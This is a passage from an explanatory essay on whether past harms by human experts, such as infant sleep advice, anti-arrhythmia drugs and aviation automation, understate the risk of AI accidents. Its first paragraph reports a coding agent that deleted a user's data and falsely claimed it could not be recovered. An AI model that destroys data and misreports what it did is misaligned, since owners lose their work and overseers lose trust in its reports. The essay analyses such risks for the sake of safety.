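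Both deletions were a foreseeable type of accident and easy to recognise afterwards, and working backups and limits on who can delete what help prevent or repair both. The agent's false statement that the data could not be recovered is less familiar. An engineer who did not know whether recovery was possible would normally try it before telling the owner that the data was lost. Lemkin discovered that the statement was false only because he tried the recovery anyway.

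## Do precedents from human experts understate the risk of AI accidents?

Someone who wanted to estimate how much damage coding agents might do could start with GitLab's engineer, who cost the company six hours of its users' changes. That accident is a human-derived precedent, meaning a past case of harm by well-meaning human experts that people use to estimate how AI may cause harm. There is an argument that such precedents make AI look safer than it is:

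1. The harms on record from human experts came from errors that other people could recognise.
2. Recognition limited the damage, because people stopped or corrected the errors.
3. AI errors are harder to foresee or recognise.
4. Precedents from human experts therefore understate the risk of AI accidents.

Whether AI errors are harder to recognise than human experts' errors depends on the error. Nearly everyone notices advice to put glue on pizza, but few people notice an invented court case. Even if AI errors are usually harder to recognise, it doesn't follow that precedents from human experts understate the risk unless AI systems also make enough errors. The claim that people could recognise the experts' errors is also less certain than it seems.

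### Experts who were wrong for decades

In 1936, the sociologist Robert K. Merton listed five reasons why deliberate actions have unanticipated results. According to Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, the two most common are ignorance and error. Another is the "imperious immediacy of interest", his term for wanting a result so much that one disregards the action's other effects. Colleagues can easily share all three because they have similar training and interests. In medicine, this has allowed harmful treatments to continue for many years.

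In the 1940s, most baby-care books told parents to put infants to sleep on their backs or sides. From the mid-1950s, many recommended the front. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock switched his advice from back to front between his 1955 and 1956 editions, and later said that a baby on its back is more likely to choke on vomit. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 83 such texts and 40 studies of cot death, and found books that recommended the front position as late as 1988.

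There was evidence against the advice by 1970. Two studies had compared babies who died with healthy babies. In their combined results, the odds of cot death were 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. This estimate is rough (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 7.47), and nobody combined the studies at the time. No further study appeared until 1986. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the advice caused about 11,000 extra deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. The figure for England and Wales assumes that, without the advice, the death rate would have been as low as it was after the government's campaign against front sleeping.

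The popularity of the advice also made the harm harder to see, because families with low-risk babies were more likely to follow it. Suppose front sleeping multiplies a baby's risk of death by six, and 1 in 2,000 low-risk babies and 3 in 2,000 high-risk babies would die sleeping on their backs. If only the low-risk families follow the advice, 6 in 2,000 babies would die on their fronts and 3 in 2,000 on their backs, so front sleeping would appear only to double the risk. The real studies fit this pattern, with an average odds ratio of 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones.

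The other case concerns heart attack survivors. Those with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and many doctors assumed that drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the treatment worked by the measure that doctors were watching. But after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The result surprised the board that monitored the trial's safety, according to an editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

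One warning had come in 1983, when a review found no evidence that such drugs reduced deaths, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. The same source cites an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of Americans a year at the peak of their use in the late 1980s. The cardiologist John Hampton recalls in the James Lind Library that in his own small trial of a similar drug, begun around 1980, nine of the 48 patients on the drug died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. If the drug had no effect, a gap at least that large in favor of placebo would occur less than 1% of the time. Hampton's team attributed the difference to chance, partly because they had set out to measure heart rhythms and not deaths. Several journals rejected the results, which finally appeared in 1993.

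Not every expert shared the mistake. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, summarises philosopher Bennett Holman's reconstruction, in which cardiologists disagreed about whether suppressing the extra beats would help most patients. Drug companies supported the researcher who led a conference on what evidence regulators should require. The conference settled on suppression of the extra beats as that evidence, and the companies then promoted the idea to doctors. If this account is right, the companies' immediate interests did as much harm as ignorance, and some people recognised the danger but could not stop it.

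These cases count against the claim that people could recognise the errors behind recorded harms. For years, hardly anyone did, and the advice seemed sensible to the people best placed to judge it. When a baby dies in its sleep or a heart patient dies suddenly, a doctor has no particular reason to suspect the treatment. Both cases are on record only because someone eventually counted the deaths. There are presumably other harmful practices that nobody has tested this way, so the record understates the harm done by human experts too.

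Counting deaths can also detect harm when nobody understands the error that caused it. CAST established that the drugs killed people, but not how. An equally good trial of an AI system could detect harm from an alien failure mode just as well. Some patients would have to be treated without the system, though, which may be hard to arrange if nearly everyone uses it.

### When does a strange error matter?

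How strange an error is and how much harm it does are separate questions. In a hypothetical case, suppose human experts err in 2% of cases and their colleagues miss 10% of those errors, so harm reaches 0.2% of cases. Suppose also that an AI system errs in only 0.5% of cases, but its errors are so unfamiliar that people miss half of them. Harm then reaches 0.25% of cases, slightly more than with the experts, even though the AI makes a quarter as many errors.

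The result is easy to reverse, as the table shows for 100,000 cases.

| | Cases with an error | Errors that slip through | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2% | 10% | 200 |
| AI | 0.5% | 50% | 250 |
| AI, slightly better checking | 0.5% | 40% | 200 |
| AI, much better checking | 0.5% | 20% | 100 |
| AI that errs less, no checking at all | 0.2% | 100% | 200 |
| Experts whose colleagues share their mistakes | 2% | 50% | 1,000 |

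At an error rate of 0.5%, the AI is more harmful than the experts only if more than 40% of its errors go uncaught. Colleagues miss one in ten of the experts' errors, so the strangeness of the AI's errors can multiply the harm by at most ten. An AI that errs less than a tenth as often as the experts is therefore safer even if nobody ever catches its errors.

This assumes that uncaught errors by people and AI are equally damaging. If an uncaught AI error did twice as much damage, the break-even point would fall from 40% to 20%.

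Whether precedents understate the risk also depends on how people use them. With the original figures, the AI causes 250 injuries. An analyst who expects it to do as much harm as the experts predicts 200, which is close. A more careful analyst might adjust for the AI making a quarter as many errors and predict 50, which is far too low. If checking improves so that it misses only 20% of the AI's errors, the AI causes 100 injuries. The expert record alone then gives twice the true number, while the record adjusted for accuracy still gives only half of it.

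The argument is therefore strongest against people who combine the human record with an AI's test scores. Nobody knows the real figures. Researchers have measured how often people miss AI errors, but in the experiments described earlier, they did not have the same people check human errors too.

A trial could settle the matter without those figures, but it would need about 140,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.2% and 0.25%. CAST could detect a difference with 1,455 patients in total because its death rates were almost five percentage points apart.

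In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn about calculations of this kind. Organisations often multiply several supposedly low probabilities of failure, get a tiny number and stop worrying, although the probabilities may be wrong and the failures may interact. The share of errors that checkers miss is especially hard to treat as a fixed number, because it depends on who they are and how much time they have.

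For example, the South Wales police used facial recognition 15 times at public events, according to *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018). The system correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thinks a police force could still use it reliably if staff checked every alarm. But an officer with a body camera who is confronting someone believed to be armed has no time to check, and a false alarm could get someone shot.

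### Normal accidents

Precedents from human experts may understate the risk of AI accidents, partly because existing safeguards fit human errors and one faulty model can give 1,000 clinics the same wrong diagnosis. A model also works faster, so it can harm more people before anyone notices the error. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients a week and follows a rule that harms one in 50 of them. If a colleague notices after a week, the rule has harmed two people. A model that follows the same rule for a million patients a week has harmed 20,000 by then. The risk to each patient is the same, but 10,000 doctors would probably not all have adopted the rule, so the largest human accidents on record may be a poor guide to the largest AI accidents.

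Some researchers go further and argue that certain AI accidents are unavoidable. They start from the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, after the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open there while a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed, and the operators, who misunderstood what was happening, reduced the flow of cooling water. Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems with two properties:

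- Complex interactions, in which the parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot directly see.
- Tight coupling, in which there is no slack between the parts, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many AI systems have both properties and may be even more prone to such accidents than nuclear power or aviation. People cannot easily see why a trained model produces an output, and many of these systems act faster than a human supervisor can. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device can itself fail or interact with the rest of the system. Operators may also be unable to learn from near misses, because nobody knows what one would look like. Maas also warns that familiar accidents with factory robots, driverless cars and chatbots could lead people to underestimate how often networked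 AI will fail and how far the damage will spread.

Systems in which several AI agents work together seem to fit Perrow's description best. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent's error can pass to the next, which accepts it as valid input. It cites a study by Barrak in which one agent made a plan, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. However, making these systems simpler may also couple their parts more tightly. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), central control has both effects, while decentralisation does the reverse.

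Perrow's theory is easy to apply too broadly. Maas lists the Challenger space shuttle among the disasters that researchers have explained with it. But according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow himself concluded that Challenger, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the Bhopal chemical leak were serious management failures, not inevitable results of the technology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that applying the theory to a particular AI system requires explaining which parts interact and how.

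Maas also recognises exceptions. People can notice errors when they have to act on a system's output and are not in a hurry. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe, which makes it easier to share lessons. The theory therefore applies much better to trading programs, cyberattacks and weapons than to a program that helps radiologists read mammograms.

Perrow is also difficult to use in support of the understatement argument because the operators at Three Mile Island were trained people running ordinary machinery, and they still did not understand what was happening in time. The human record therefore already includes accidents that are hard to recognise. If AI makes them more common, that may be because it adds speed and complexity, not because its errors are alien.

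### Why the human record could overstate the risk

AI systems sometimes make fewer errors than people, and driverless taxis seem to have far fewer injury crashes. Engineers can also test a program in ways that nobody could test a doctor. They can give it the same case 1,000 times, or change one detail and run it again, as Anthropic did when it replayed its model's break-in. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a language model the same question repeatedly in slightly different words and combining the answers, which a human expert would soon refuse to do. Combining answers helps only with errors that vary between attempts.

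When engineers find a fault in an AI system, they can correct every copy at once, but medicine has no equivalent. Gilbert and colleagues found that by the early 1990s most books had stopped recommending that infants sleep on their fronts, but they did not consistently recommend the back, the safest position, until 1995. A correction to an AI system can also fail everywhere at once, as Waymo's first school-bus update did.

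In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society can manage AI accidents much as it manages accidents with other technologies, because companies that cause accidents lose customers and licences, and regulation can fill the gaps. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo had both the best safety record and the most success, while Cruise was shutting down and Uber had sold its self-driving unit. They think the safety records helped cause these outcomes.

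Their argument depends on people being able to tell which product caused the harm, which is fairly easy after a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the recommendation systems do and market pressure has not made companies careful enough. Harm was also hard to trace in the medical cases. No parent could have linked a cot death to a particular book, and Spock's book presumably lost no readers because of such deaths. Bad advice from a chatbot would often be just as hard to trace.

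Kroll and colleagues object to the premise that AI is so alien that safety has to be reinvented for it. They reviewed disasters including Challenger and Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. In their view, people usually know about the hazard before such a disaster, but rushed schedules, poor communication or financial incentives keep the organisation from acting. Engineers knew that Challenger's rubber seals could fail. Similarly, in Holman's account of the heart drugs, some cardiologists had doubts that did not prevail.

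This is good evidence that hazards can be known and still ignored, but weaker evidence of how many hazards nobody knew about. Investigators looking back from a disaster can nearly always find someone who gave a warning, but they don't usually count similar warnings that weren't followed by a disaster. KataGo's weakness against rings of stones is a counterexample from AI, since apparently nobody had noticed it beforehand.

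Dietterich is more optimistic than Perrow about what good organisations can do to avoid accidents. Researchers studied aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids that had avoided serious accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations investigate near misses, keep some people constantly aware of the whole operation, practise dealing with surprises and let anyone raise an alarm and halt work. Dietterich concludes that people should not deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot reach this standard.

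Few organisations may soon match the safety norms of mature industries. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) points out that those industries developed their norms over decades, often after accidents. Normalization of deviance is a gradual process in which people break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the violation comes to seem normal. This could easily happen with an AI system that is right 99.5% of the time, because a user who skips the check 100 times has about a 60% chance that none of the unchecked outputs is wrong.

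### Is aviation a closer precedent?

Any precedent can mislead when people apply it to cases unlike the original. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, CAST included only people who had recently had heart attacks, but doctors later applied its warning to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. Applying precedents from human experts to AI may go even further beyond the evidence. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) instead draws lessons from software that controls dangerous equipment. Aviation has a long record of using such software, and the software's failures resemble AI failures in some ways that doctors' errors do not.

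On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The stall warning sounded, but it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer treated it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the speed reading became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but the automation had left them with an unfamiliar situation and a misleading signal.

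Boeing's 737 MAX is an even closer precedent. The plane had new software that could push its nose down, and in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, it did so repeatedly because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The crashes killed 346 people. A human pilot who could see the horizon would be very unlikely to keep steering towards the ground because of a single instrument reading. Every plane of this type had the same software, and pilots had only minutes to respond. It was possible to recognise the failure, though. The day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault in the same plane and recovered by switching off the motor that moved the tail.

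According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing had itself relied on a precedent, telling regulators that the software's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that the company did not tell pilots about. It relied on one sensor instead of the two used in the tanker.

Aviation has examples of several problems that the record of human experts mostly lacks, including faults in every copy, failures that are odd by human standards, and supervisors who have almost no time to take over. That makes it a better guide to AI that controls machinery, but it could still understate the risk. Engineers write flight software as explicit rules for a limited set of conditions, so investigators can usually work out from the recorded data which rule caused an accident. Nobody can do this reliably for a large trained model.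 Aviation also has flight recorders, compulsory investigations and regulators who can ground a fleet, as they did within days of the second 737 MAX crash.

Accident precedents could also overstate the risk, because people investigate crashes but not the flights that automation saves. Commercial flying became much safer in the decades when airlines automated it, although better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed. A list of automation disasters leaves out this improvement.

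For AI that gives advice, Spock's book may be a better precedent than an autopilot. The advice was plausible, reached millions of homes and raised the risk of an event rare in any one family. A chatbot that gave parents equally bad advice today could spread it much faster. Its developer could correct the advice in a day, but only after someone had compared babies whose parents followed it with babies whose parents did not.
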